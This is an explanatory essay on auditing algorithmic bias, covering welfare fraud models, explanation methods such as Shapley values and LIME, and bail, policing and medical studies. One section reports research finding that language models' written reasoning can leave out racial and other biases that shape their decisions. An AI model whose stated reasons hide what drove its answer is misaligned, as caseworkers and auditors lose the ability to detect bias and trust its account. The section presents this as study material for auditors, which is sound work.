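Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to look for fraud in applications for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. In December 2024 the Guardian reported on the department's internal fairness analysis, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request. The department had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" linked to people's age, disability, marital status and nationality. It had blacked out the details, so readers could not tell which age groups or nationalities the model flagged more often, and it had not analysed race or sex. The department kept using the model, arguing that a person always makes the final decision. A government department can run tests that outsiders cannot, but it also chooses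 which groups to test and how much to publish.

### Denmark

Amnesty International investigated Udbetaling Danmark, the Danish welfare agency, between 2022 and 2024 without access to a model or outcome data. It explains in GIJN's *How We Did It* that it relied on redacted documents and 34 interviews with officials, researchers and people affected by the agency's checks, as well as group discussions with disabled people.

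The documents described two models in some detail. "Really Single" is meant to identify people who claim a single person's benefit but live with a partner. A chart of its SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to the model's output, showed that the model gave a lot of weight to scores for housing and for "atypical" residents. Amnesty argued that this could count against multigenerational households, which are common among migrants. "Model Abroad" scores people on their ties to countries outside the European Economic Area.

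This is good evidence that the agency looked at traits linked to national origin, but it doesn't show how many more migrants the models flagged or whether their predictions were wrong more often for migrants. The interviews showed what the checks were like for the people involved, one of whom compared living under suspicion to having a gun pointed at them.

The Danish authorities disputed parts of the findings. The agency refused to share its code and data, saying the data were too sensitive and that fraudsters could exploit details of the models. Amnesty asked instead for results by group, but the agency said it had no demographic data of the kind requested and continually overwrote its records of which cases the models had rated high-risk. If so, the agency could not have used past scores to check its own models for bias either.

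## When do explanations fail to reveal the bias?

An explanation method uses only the model, the features and, in some cases, the training labels. None of these contains the true outcome. If investigators record one group's honest mistakes as fraud, an explanation can show how the model reproduces their verdicts, but not that the verdicts are wrong.

Imagine two versions of the welfare office, each with 1,000 claimants in group A and 1,000 in group B. In the accurate office, investigators judge every case correctly, and group B commits more fraud. In the biased office, the two groups commit the same amount of fraud, but investigators record 100 of group B's honest mistakes as fraud.

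| | Accurate office | Biased office |
|---|---|---|
| True fraud in group A | 100 | 100 |
| True fraud in group B | 200 | 100 |
| Recorded fraud in group A | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded fraud in group B | 200 | 200 |

Suppose the two offices' files match row by row. Training with the same settings then produces the same model in both, and every explanation method gives the same result. In symbols,

model = train(X, Y) and explanation = explain(model, X, Y),

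where X stands for the features and Y for the labels. The true outcome, Y*, appears in neither expression, so it can change without changing the explanation.

To tell the two offices apart, somebody has to measure Y* without relying on the investigators. An independent assessor could reread 40 of group B's fraud files, with names and details about language removed. The assessor should find fraud in all 40 if the office is accurate, but about 20 honest mistakes if it is biased. However, if the investigator never recorded the claimant's side of the story, the assessor may repeat the error. Researchers found the bias in the American hospital algorithm through a similar comparison, because they could compare its scores with blood pressure readings and laboratory results.

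Pi (2023), in *Beyond XAI*, criticizes explanation methods for often checking whether a model uses features tied to a protected characteristic without checking whether the data are free of bias.

### What a suspicious feature can suggest

An explanation can be more useful than the two offices suggest, because the people who read it often know things that aren't in the records. The doctors in the pneumonia project, for example, knew that asthma doesn't protect people, so they could look for another cause of the low risk scores.

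A welfare office usually has weaker knowledge. Suppose its model adds a lot of points for a failed language test. People who read Dutch or English badly may break reporting rules by accident, or investigators may believe them less, or both. The explanation doesn't show which is true, but the office can use it to decide which files to reread first.

An explanation can show nothing suspicious even when the model is biased. If group B is sicker than group A but the records don't show it, a model trained on those records may give both groups similar scores, and no feature linked to group B will stand out. An accurate model would have given group B higher scores, but a list of the features that raised each score gives an auditor no reason to look for that missing difference.

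### When related features share the effect

An explanation can also hide a bias that is plainly in the model. Suppose a model uses three yes-or-no columns, which record whether a claimant is in group B, whether they need an interpreter and whether they failed the language test. For simplicity, suppose everyone in group B has a "yes" in all three columns and everyone in group A has a "no". Recorded fraud is 12 percentage points higher in group B. The algorithm can assign this whole difference to one column or spread it over several, and its predictions will be equally accurate.

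| | Weight on group | Weight on interpreter | Weight on language test | Group's Shapley share | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Model 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |

If the groups are the same size, a member of group B scores 6 points above the average. The Shapley shares in the table are interventional, meaning they ignore the links between features, so they divide those 6 points in proportion to the weights. Each real claimant gets the same score from all three models, but an auditor who looked only at the group column would find a strong bias in Model 1 and none in Model 3.

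Observational Shapley values would give the group column 2 points in all three models because, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes, correlated inputs share the credit. But each column's share then shrinks as related columns are added. With 20 language columns instead of two, roughly as in Rotterdam, the group column would get 6 ÷ 21, or about 0.3 points, and would look trivial next to an unrelated feature with 1 point.

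*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that both versions have serious drawbacks. To calculate observational values, an auditor needs another model of how the features are related, which may be wrong. Interventional values depend on the model's scores for unrealistic people, such as a member of group A who needs an interpreter. This office has never had such a claimant, so nothing in the model's training data shows what the score should be.

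An auditor who knows which columns belong together can solve much of the problem by adding up their shares, which come to 6 points in each of the three models. The Rotterdam reporters did something similar when they changed all the language variables at once. Grouping columns is much harder when the proxy is a mixture of many weak clues, like the patterns in the redacted applications that still revealed an applicant's gender.

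Strong correlation between two columns is enough to make an audit unreliable, even though real columns are never perfect copies of each other. Training usually involves random choices, and a number called the seed determines them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two features are strongly correlated and about equally important, auditors who examine models trained on the same data with different seeds can reach opposite conclusions about whether the model relies on a protected characteristic. For such a pair, the paper compares the reliability of an audit based on one model to a coin flip. An auditor who has to get three characteristics right, each with its own such pair, has a one in eight chance of success.

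The paper recommends training several models and using the consensus of their explanations. An office can do this with its own data, but an outsider who has only the finished model can't. The result also doesn't apply to features that clearly dominate the others, so it is no reason to doubt that age mattered a great deal in Rotterdam's model.

Many researchers have overlooked these problems. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, reviewed 175 articles that link explanations to fairness and sorted their claims into seven types. Many of the claims were vague about which kind of fairness they meant or how an explanation would bring it about. Some articles assumed that if race or gender had low importance in a model, statistical parity was guaranteed. Deck and colleagues point out that low importance is neither sufficient nor necessary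 for parity. Model 3 shows why it isn't sufficient, and it isn't necessary because a model may have to use the characteristic to flag groups at the same rate when they differ in other ways.

The survey's search ended in September 2022, so it can't show whether newer work is more careful. Its advice still seems sensible: anyone who claims that an explanation supports fairness should say which explanation method they mean, which kind of fairness it supports, how it does so and who benefits.

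### Explanations that fit some groups better than others

Some methods explain a complicated model by fitting a simpler one that imitates it. LIME, one of the most widely used, makes many slightly altered copies of a person's data, runs the model on them, fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores and presents the weights as the explanation. Fidelity is how closely the simpler model matches the original, and it can be high on average but poor for a small group.

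In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity separately for groups defined by sex or race. They used four datasets covering income, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. On each dataset they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, then explained both with LIME, SHAP and two methods that imitate the whole model.

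The largest gap came from LIME's explanations of the neural network for the bar exam. For the worst-served of five racial groups, the explanations agreed with the model 21.4 percentage points less often than they did on average. In six of the eight tests of LIME, though, the gap was 2 points or less. The worst-served group was not always a minority. SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its shares then add up exactly to the model's score, but gaps appeared when it used only some features. An office that prints only the three main reasons in a decision letter could therefore give some groups a less accurate account than others.

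Balagopalan and colleagues also proved how such errors distort an audit. If an auditor measures statistical parity on the imitation instead of the model, then

apparent gap = real gap + (average error in group B − average error in group A).

Suppose the model flags 30 per cent of group B and 10 per cent of group A, while the imitation flags 18 per cent of group B and 10 per cent of group A. The imitation's average error is −12 points for group B and 0 for group A, so the auditor sees a gap of 8 points when the real one is 20. If group B makes up a tenth of all claimants, the imitation could still match the model for nearly 99 per cent of claimants.

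Training the models to be fairer usually reduced the fidelity gaps but didn't remove them. Balancing the groups in the data used to train the explanations helped in some cases and made things worse in others. The simplest solution here is to measure statistical parity on the model's decisions, which an auditor must be able to obtain to run LIME anyway.

### False alarms

Explanations can also suggest a bias in a model that treats groups almost equally. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) trained five models to tell doctors from nurses in photographs. They varied the share of men among the doctors in the training data, with the opposite share among the nurses, so that some models learned to associate men or women with one job.

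They then used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most affected the prediction. They examined 200 explanations for each model. They counted an explanation as biased if it highlighted a face, hair or headwear typical of one gender, and as unbiased if it highlighted something like a stethoscope. The accuracy gap in the table is the difference in accuracy between groups.

| Men to women among doctors in the training data | Accuracy gap (points) | Explanations that looked biased | Wrong predictions among these |
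|---|---|---|---|
| Only men | 19.4 | 19% | 19 of 38 |
| 3 to 1 | 3.7 | 20% | 13 of 40 |
| Equal | 2.0 | 16% | 7 of 32 |
| 1 to 3 | 9.2 | 18% | 8 of 36 |
| Only women | 25.9 | 19% | 14 of 38 |

The accuracy gap varied more than tenfold, but the share of explanations that looked biased hardly changed. With 200 explanations for each model, the difference between 16 and 20 per cent could easily be due to chance. An auditor who saw only the model trained on equal numbers would find 32 suspicious images and could not know that this is about as low as the figure gets.

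The last column tracks the bias better, but Tong and Kagal had to know which predictions were wrong to fill it in. Their exact figures won't apply to a model of welfare fraud, which is very different from a model of photographs. The general problem probably still applies, because almost any model trained on records about people will give some weight to features that differ between groups.

### How people respond to explanations

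Even an accurate explanation helps only if its users recognise the bias and act on it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 350 people recruited online in the United States. Participants saw predictions from a model that favoured men, then judged whether loan applicants would repay on time.

The researchers took applicants from real loan records and gave them a made-up gender or university. Some participants saw the applicant's gender, which the model used directly. Others saw the university, which acted as a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. Participants judged ten applicants, and the model predicted that 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women would repay on time. Some participants also saw an explanation, a bar chart of how much each feature had counted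 for or against the applicant.

| Effect of adding explanations | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness, from 1 to 5 | Fell by 0.89 | No clear change |
| Share of women accepted | Fell by 13 points | Fell by 7 points |
| Women's acceptance rate divided by men's | Fell by 0.13 | Fell by 0.10 |

Explanations helped participants notice the bias only when gender was on the screen. Whether or not gender was shown, participants accepted fewer women with explanations than without them. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped participants rationalise the model's predictions, and the participants' written comments fit this. Those who saw that a women's college had counted against an applicant sometimes concluded that it wasn't a good college. One participant, who had been told about the bias, wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably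 has a good reason to".

Accuracy rose slightly when people had explanations, by 4 points with gender and 2 with university. But the researchers had assigned genders so that women appeared to repay late more often, and they calculated accuracy on that basis, so agreeing with the biased model counted as being right.

After the first ten applicants, participants learned that the model accepted women at about 65 per cent of the rate for men. Some of those who saw universities also got a chart showing which colleges had mostly female students. They then judged ten more applicants. Among people with explanations, learning both facts raised the share of women they accepted by 10 percentage points and the ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's by 0.16. Among people without explanations, the same information made them rate the model as less fair but didn't clearly change their decisions.

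This is limited support for giving people both explanations and disclosures, because most of the improvement only undid the harm from the explanations. People who had both accepted women at a ratio only 0.03 higher than people who had neither, and that difference could be chance. The experiment also had no group that judged the second set of applicants without any disclosure. All the participants had just answered questions about fairness, so those questions may have caused some of the change.

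The participants were not loan officers and had nothing at stake. Child protection workers, who often dispute their tool's scores, might respond differently. Still, an agency that adds explanations to its scores should test how they affect decisions about each group, rather than assume that staff will correct a bias when they are shown evidence of it.

### A language model's stated reasons

A language model's written reasoning may leave out something that affected its answer. Many of these models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer, which can look like a better explanation because a caseworker could read the model's stated reasons for recommending an investigation.

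*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looks for biases that change a model's decisions but rarely appear in its stated reasoning. One experiment compares two models, both built on the base model Qwen2.5-32B. Only one was further trained as a "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length. Each model had three such biases, one of which concerned race or ethnicity.

Earlier work by Chua and Evans was more encouraging about reasoning models, but it tested artificial cues that researchers plant in a question. *Biases in the Blind Spot* suggests that models can recognise and mention such cues more easily than biases they absorbed in training. If so, tests with planted cues will make stated reasons look more reliable than they are in ordinary casework. Two models are limited evidence about reasoning models in general, and both are well behind the best current ones, but they are enough to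 show that a council can't clear a model of racial bias by searching its reasons for mentions of race.

A safer approach is to infer from a model's decisions what influenced them. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) does this for hiring, with 29 language models and 177 occupations. The researchers generated profiles of candidates with measured qualifications and a stated race, gender and disability status, then estimated how much weight each model gave each attribute. The models favoured women and Black candidates and penalised disabled candidates. Decades of experiments with human employers have found the opposite racial bias, so an auditor who tested only for bias against Black candidates could have missed the models' preference for them.

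Because the profiles stated each characteristic openly, this method doesn't show how a model treats someone whose ethnicity is apparent only from their name or their written English. A council could test for that by changing those details in real case notes and rerunning the model, as in the study of gender in London care records.

### Adding knowledge from outside the model

If an explanation leaves out the link between a proxy and a protected characteristic, one response is to add it. Sonna and Grastien (2025) do this with abductive explanations in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*. An abductive explanation is a set of a person's features, none of them unnecessary, that guarantees the decision whatever the person's other features are.

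Sonna and Grastien call an explanation a factor of proxy discrimination if it omits the protected characteristic but everyone it applies to has the same one. They give the example of Yahya, a fictional man whom a model trained on German bank data rates as a good credit risk. The explanation includes his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, that he is borrowing for a car and that he is single, but not his gender. The data contain no single woman who borrowed for a car, so among the people in the data, this explanation can apply only to men.

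They also proved that, when such a link exists, the usual test can find bias in only one of two models that make the same decision about every real person. The test changes the protected characteristic and nothing else, so its result can depend on how a model treats combinations of characteristics that no real person has. Models 1 and 3 in the earlier example differ in this way.

A decision that relies on a proxy may still be fair. The model had a matching explanation for women that also led to a good rating, with the same age, savings and loan length but a different marital status. Sonna and Grastien therefore conclude that Yahya's treatment was fair, and that a model may sometimes need to use gender or a proxy to treat equally qualified men and women alike.

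The method shows hidden links to someone reading a single decision, but it has been tried on only one simplified dataset. It also detects only links without exceptions. In the East and West example, 80 per cent of East's claimants belonged to group B, so a rule that must hold for everyone in East would miss this proxy. The rule about single women is also doubtful, since single women do borrow for cars. Their absence from the data probably reflects how the bank chose or recorded its customers.

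### Pairing explanations with outcome tests

Some researchers cited by Deck and colleagues argue that auditors don't need explanations, because they can measure a model's decisions and errors directly. This is right if the only question is whether the model flags one group more often. These measurements are also harder to manipulate than explanations, since a developer can deliberately make a biased model's explanations look fair.

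But an outcome test can miss unequal reasoning. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) imagine two loan applicants who differ only in their group. A model approves both, but it penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. The outcomes are equal, but if both applicants had slightly more debt, the model might reject only one. Methods that see only a model's inputs and outputs can find unfairness, but Popoola and Sheppard conclude that they can't certify that the model's reasoning is fair.

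An outcome test also fails if it uses the same biased label as the model. In the biased office, if the model flagged an honest claimant whom an investigator had recorded as a fraudster, the flag would count as a correct prediction rather than a false positive. The test needs an outcome from another source, such as the hospital records of injuries in the Colorado child protection trial.

The welfare office could use an explanation to reduce the work such a test takes. Suppose the Shapley shares show that language features raise many scores. The office picks 100 fraud files in which those features added a lot to the score and 100 in which they added nothing, and an assessor rereads them all without seeing the scores or any details about language. If the assessor overturns 40 verdicts in the first set and 10 in the second, the investigators have probably been harsher on people with poor language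 skills. If the numbers are about equal, such harshness is a much less likely cause of the language effect.

The assessor should also reread some files in which the investigator recorded the claimant's error as an honest mistake, because the bias could be leniency towards fluent claimants. None of this covers people the office never investigated, so it would still need to check some of them at random.

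## Can a model be used as evidence about the institution that produced its data?

When the welfare office uses Shapley shares to choose which files an assessor rereads, it uses its model to learn about its own investigators. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein made a general case for this in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). An official who turns somebody down may forget the reasons, hide them or never have known them, and nobody can rerun the decision with only the applicant's sex changed. But people who build a model must choose which past cases to train it on, which outcome it should predict and which features it may use. An investigator can examine each of these choices and run the finished model on any number of altered applications. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) similarly trace the failures of algorithms in criminal justice to the choices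 of the people who build them.

Using a model as evidence about an institution depends on somebody keeping the records and handing them over, which welfare agencies have seldom done as fully as Rotterdam. Even full access may not be enough, because a model's code doesn't show whether the decisions it learned from were fair.

A model's value as evidence also depends on whose conduct is in question. Rotterdam's model is direct evidence of how the city ranked people while it used the model, regardless of how its investigators had acted before. It is much weaker evidence of how those investigators had judged the 12,707 cases in the training data. The St George's program is stronger evidence about the selectors, because Franglen built it to copy their gradings and it matched them closely.

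### Comparing judges with a model

Researchers can also build a model to study decisions that people made without one. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues did this for bail hearings in New York City, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or to jail before trial. They trained a model to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date. The data had a selective labels problem, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have turned up if released.

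A model can be compared with judges using only defendants whose behaviour the court observed, because some judges are more lenient than others although they see similar defendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 16 of those miss a court date. Strict judges release 80 of every 100, and 12 miss one. The model then picks the 10 riskiest of the 90 people whom the lenient judges released. If 7 of those 10 missed a court date, jailing all 10 would leave 80 people free, of whom 9 missed a date, compared with 12 for the strict judges. The model would have done better than the strict judges at the same release rate.

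In a broader simulation, the model could cut missed court dates and similar failures by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without more failures. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time. These figures are less certain than the comparison between lenient and strict judges, because they assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records.

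The study is good evidence that judges ranked defendants badly. Of the 1 per cent whom the model rated riskiest, judges released nearly half, and more than half of those released missed a court date. According to Courthouse News, a later paper by Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20 per cent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. But a judge can misjudge risk without treating Black and white defendants differently, so mistakes alone don't prove discrimination.

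### How much of the gap in bail decisions is discrimination?

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) examines discrimination directly by testing whether New York judges released white and Black defendants at different rates when their misconduct if released would have been the same. Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. The table uses invented numbers for one judge.

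| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would commit misconduct if released | 200 | 400 |
| Released, then committed misconduct | 120 | 220 |
| Released, no misconduct | 680 | 480 |
| Release rate, everyone | 80% | 70% |
| Release rate, those who would commit misconduct | 60% | 55% |
| Release rate, those who would not | 85% | 80% |

This judge's overall gap is 10 points, but it is 5 points among defendants who would behave the same way. So half of the gap comes from treating similar defendants differently, and half from a difference in risk.

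The court's records contain every number needed for this calculation except those in the second row. To estimate them, Arnold and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. If one judge released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the rate for all defendants. No judge does, so the researchers extended the trend among the most lenient ones. For example, if 34 per cent of the Black defendants released by judges with an 80 per cent release rate commit misconduct, and the figure is 37 per cent for judges with a 90 per cent release rate, a straight line gives 40 per cent at full release. This extrapolation is the method's main weakness, though the main finding held when the researchers tried several versions.

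In the real data, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By the most conservative estimate, 4.2 of those points, or 62 per cent, remained between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About 87 per cent of judges had such a gap, and it was larger among stricter judges and those who saw fewer Black defendants. Results from a further model suggested that the causes were racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which a judge treats individuals according to the average risk of their group.

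A more familiar method would compare defendants with the same criminal history and type of charge. When Arnold and colleagues added those facts to their analysis, the 4.2-point gap shrank by 0.7 points. But a judge may disadvantage Black defendants by giving too much weight to old convictions, so holding convictions fixed hides part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

### Controlling for too much

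Economists call this included-variable bias. For example, the employer in the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) required a high school diploma for promotion. This rule excluded most of its Black employees, although a diploma had little to do with doing the job well. A statistician who compared only employees with the same education could have found no racial gap in promotions, because the comparison would have removed the effect of the diploma rule.

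Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, use a predictive model to avoid this. They studied 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. An officer may frisk a stopped person who seems to be carrying a weapon. The researchers first trained a model on frisks from 2008 and 2009 to estimate each person's chance of having a weapon, R. They then applied it to the later stops and fitted the equation

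P(frisk) = β(group) + β(R) × R.

The difference between two groups' β(group) values is the gap in frisk rates at equal risk. Facts such as "furtive movements" count only to the extent that they help predict a weapon.

| Comparison with white pedestrians | Extra frisks of Black and Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 13 to 14 points |
| Adjusting for everything officers recorded | 3 to 4 points |
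| Adjusting for the risk of a weapon | About 15 points |

The usual adjustment removes most of the gap because officers recorded details that were linked to race but did little to predict whether someone was armed. The gap at equal risk is larger than the unadjusted gap because the white pedestrians officers stopped were, on average, more likely to be armed.

"Weapon found" is a more reliable label than "fraud found" because it depends much less on an officer's opinion. But the data record weapons only for people whom officers frisked, and officers saw things they didn't write down. Jung and colleagues therefore calculated how wrong their estimates would have to be to change the result. As a benchmark, they removed 20 recorded circumstances from the model, which changed the estimated risks by 0.7 percentage points on average. That is a large change, given that only 1.7 per cent of frisks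 found a weapon. Even with errors of that size, the gap would still be at least 7.5 percentage points.

### What doctors' grades missed in painful knees

In the police and bail studies, the researchers compared decisions with outcomes. In a study of knee pain, Pierson and colleagues used a model to examine the measurement doctors base their decisions on. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes the study as a new kind of project because its aim from the start was to remedy a health disparity.

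Black patients with osteoarthritis report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays radiologists grade as equally severe. According to Stanford HAI, this led some people to wonder whether stress or something else outside the knee made the pain worse. But the grade itself could be missing something.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* reports that they used 2,877 people for training and kept 1,295 others for the final test. They measured the racial gap in pain among people with equally severe disease, judging severity first by the radiologists' grade and then by the network's score. For example, if the unadjusted gap was 10 points, a severity measure that reduced it to 8 would account for 20 per cent of the gap.

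The radiologists' grade accounted for 9 per cent of the racial gap in pain, and the network's score accounted for 43 per cent. Results were similar for patients with low incomes and for those with less education. Much of the extra pain therefore seems to have a cause that is visible in the knee but not captured by the grade. Networks trained on equally large sets without Black or poorer patients did worse, so the mix of patients in the training data also mattered.

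A network trained on the radiologists' grades would have learned to miss what the radiologists missed. The study is therefore a good reason to ask the people affected when an institution's label is in doubt. A welfare office could likewise ask claimants why they failed to declare a payment, though claimants have a stronger reason to lie about this than patients have to lie about pain.

The result doesn't show that radiologists graded Black patients unfairly, because they could have applied the standard scale perfectly to every X-ray and the scale could still have missed the source of the pain. Researchers also need to rule out that the network detects race from the image and predicts more pain for Black patients, which would shrink the gap without finding anything in the knee that explains the pain. One way to check is to test whether the network's scores track pain among patients of the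 same race.

### Faults in the system and faults in society

All of these studies needed outcome data from many people, but a person rejected by a model may have only a letter giving the reasons. Fahimi and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for working from such a letter to a remedy. It combines Lopez's distinction between socio-technical and societal bias with the philosopher Nancy Fraser's two forms of justice, recognition (respecting people's identities) and redistribution (changing who has money and resources).

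The reader of an explanation first asks whether the decision relied on a trait such as gender, or on a proxy for it. If so, the reader then asks whether that use matches reality. If it departs from reality because of a structural inequality, the explanation is a "socio-technical diagnosis". The fault is in the system, so the institution can repair it and the person affected can challenge it legally. If the use matches an unjust reality, the explanation is a "societal diagnosis", and the main remedy is political.

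Fahimi and colleagues illustrate this with two fictional letters, each listing the three features that counted most in the decision. In the first, a technology company rejects an applicant because she has less than three years' experience in the sector, went to an all-female college and can't program in Java. The college is an obvious proxy for gender. The model may have learned to prefer men because most of the CVs it was trained on came from men, and the law forbids employers to discriminate by gender. Fahimi and colleagues therefore conclude that the system is faulty. The company could rebalance the data, and the letter might support a legal claim against it.

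In the second case, a bank refuses a loan because the customer opened her oldest account ten years ago, has four credit cards and has no real estate loan. Women have historically owned less property than men, so the last reason can act as a proxy for gender even though it looks neutral. Only a reader who already knows this history would notice the connection. Fahimi and colleagues treat a real estate loan as a legitimate sign of financial reliability, so they identify the problem as an inequality in society.

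Fahimi and colleagues admit that the boundary between faulty data and societal bias is hard to draw, and they return to their own hiring case to show why. The CVs might misrepresent how many qualified women there are, which would be a fault in the data, or they might accurately reflect an industry that employs few women, which would make the bias societal. They conclude that the choice depends partly on which version of reality one accepts.

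This is true, but part of the difficulty comes from using a different standard in each example. They compare the hiring model with what the law says should happen, and the credit model with what they assume does happen. If we ask in both cases whether the feature predicts the real outcome equally well for men and women, some of the ambiguity goes away. Suppose the bank finds these default rates among otherwise similar customers:

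| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Has a real estate loan | 4% | 4% |
| Has no real estate loan | 8% | 4% |

If half of the customers without such a loan are women, a model that ignores gender will give everyone without one a risk of 6 per cent, which is too high for the women and too low for the men. The letter would be the same as in the original example, but the bank would now have a fault it could repair. If the women's rate were also 8 per cent, the societal diagnosis would stand. The bank would therefore need its repayment records, rather than the explanation, to tell which diagnosis is right.

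For the hiring model, the company would need to know how well graduates of women's colleges do the job, and it can't observe that for people it never hired. Rebalancing the data may not fix the problem either if the added women's CVs have the same biased labels.

The framework is still useful for deciding where to take a complaint. A single applicant rarely has the time, money or background knowledge to act on an explanation, so Fahimi and colleagues suggest that people share their letters with civil society organisations. A group that collected 500 letters could check whether women's colleges kept appearing among the reasons, though it would see only the reasons the company chose to print. Fahimi and colleagues also say that finding a societal bias can be a reason not to use a system at all, so the division between technical and political remedies is less strict than it first appears.

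### From a learned pattern to proof

A pattern in a model can prove that an institution discriminated only if someone has compared the institution's decisions with an outcome the institution did not create. Weapons and reported pain are good examples of such outcomes. A new arrest is a less clear example because it is mostly independent of the bail judge but depends on the police.

Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods may account for part of the difference in risk they measured. They hold such differences fixed to isolate what the judges did. Suppose that, in the table for one judge, a quarter of the Black defendants' recorded misconduct consisted of arrests that police would not have made if the defendants were white. Without those arrests, the gap among people who would not commit misconduct would grow from 5 points to 8.6. The original 5 points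 would still be evidence against the judge, but they would understate the total disadvantage.

The comparison also has to cover people whom the institution did not select. New York's courts made this possible by assigning cases almost at random, and a welfare office could do the same with its investigators. Suppose two investigators each receive 200 random files from group B, and one records fraud in 40 per cent of them and the other in 15 per cent. Differences between the two sets of claimants can hardly explain such a large gap, so at least one investigator is wrong. If the same investigators showed no such gap on group A's files, that would point to unequal treatment. However, this check would miss a prejudice that all the investigators share, so the office would still need an independent assessor.

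Arnold and colleagues write that showing a gap at equal risk would probably be necessary, but perhaps not sufficient, to win a disparate impact case in the United States. A court might also ask whether another rule could achieve the same aim with a smaller gap, and a model can help answer that. Jung and colleagues found that officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40 per cent of the time. They point out that officers could find almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks if they frisked only people with a high chance of carrying one.

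The direction of a gap can also depend on which people are compared. Among low-risk pedestrians, officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people, but among high-risk pedestrians they frisked Hispanic people less often. Jung and colleagues note that the law has not settled which comparison should count.

Proving intent requires different evidence. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's 2021 version of *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* explains that a US claim of disparate treatment (deliberate discrimination) generally requires more than statistics. It says that 87 per cent of judges "discriminate against Black defendants", while the published article says that their decisions have a disparate impact. The estimate didn't change, but the later wording is safer because the data show what the judges did, not why. An investigator would look for evidence of intent in documents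 or testimony, such as the notes in the Dutch tax authorities' fraud register.

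## Can the bias be corrected once it has been found?

Amsterdam's welfare department found a bias in its model before using it on anyone, and tried to remove it. The department began designing the model, Smart Check, in 2019 to choose which new welfare applications to investigate. Until then, caseworkers had read every application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit some homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those investigations, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected that the model would keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection and save €2.4 million.

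The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model with one curve per feature. Its 15 features covered applicants' addresses and housing, earlier benefits, assets and income, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the model in the Algorithm Register. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an enforcement officer, who checked whether it needed an investigation. If it did, a second officer investigated, and someone in another department made the final decision.

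The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. More than half of the training files were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 per cent of people.

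### Objections from welfare recipients

In autumn 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city on welfare. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council asked the city to stop. It argued that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without democratic control. It also said that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's data was disproportionate.

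Some arithmetic supports that last objection. Suppose a model flags 60 per cent of fraudulent applications and 10 per cent of honest ones. Out of 1,000 applications, 30 of them fraudulent, it would flag 18 fraudulent ones and 97 honest ones, so 84 per cent of its flags would be wrong. The city could answer that it was looking for all serious errors, which are more common than fraud.

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city removed year of birth and some other variables in response to the council, but continued the project.

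### What the first test found

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these results for the original model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
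| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

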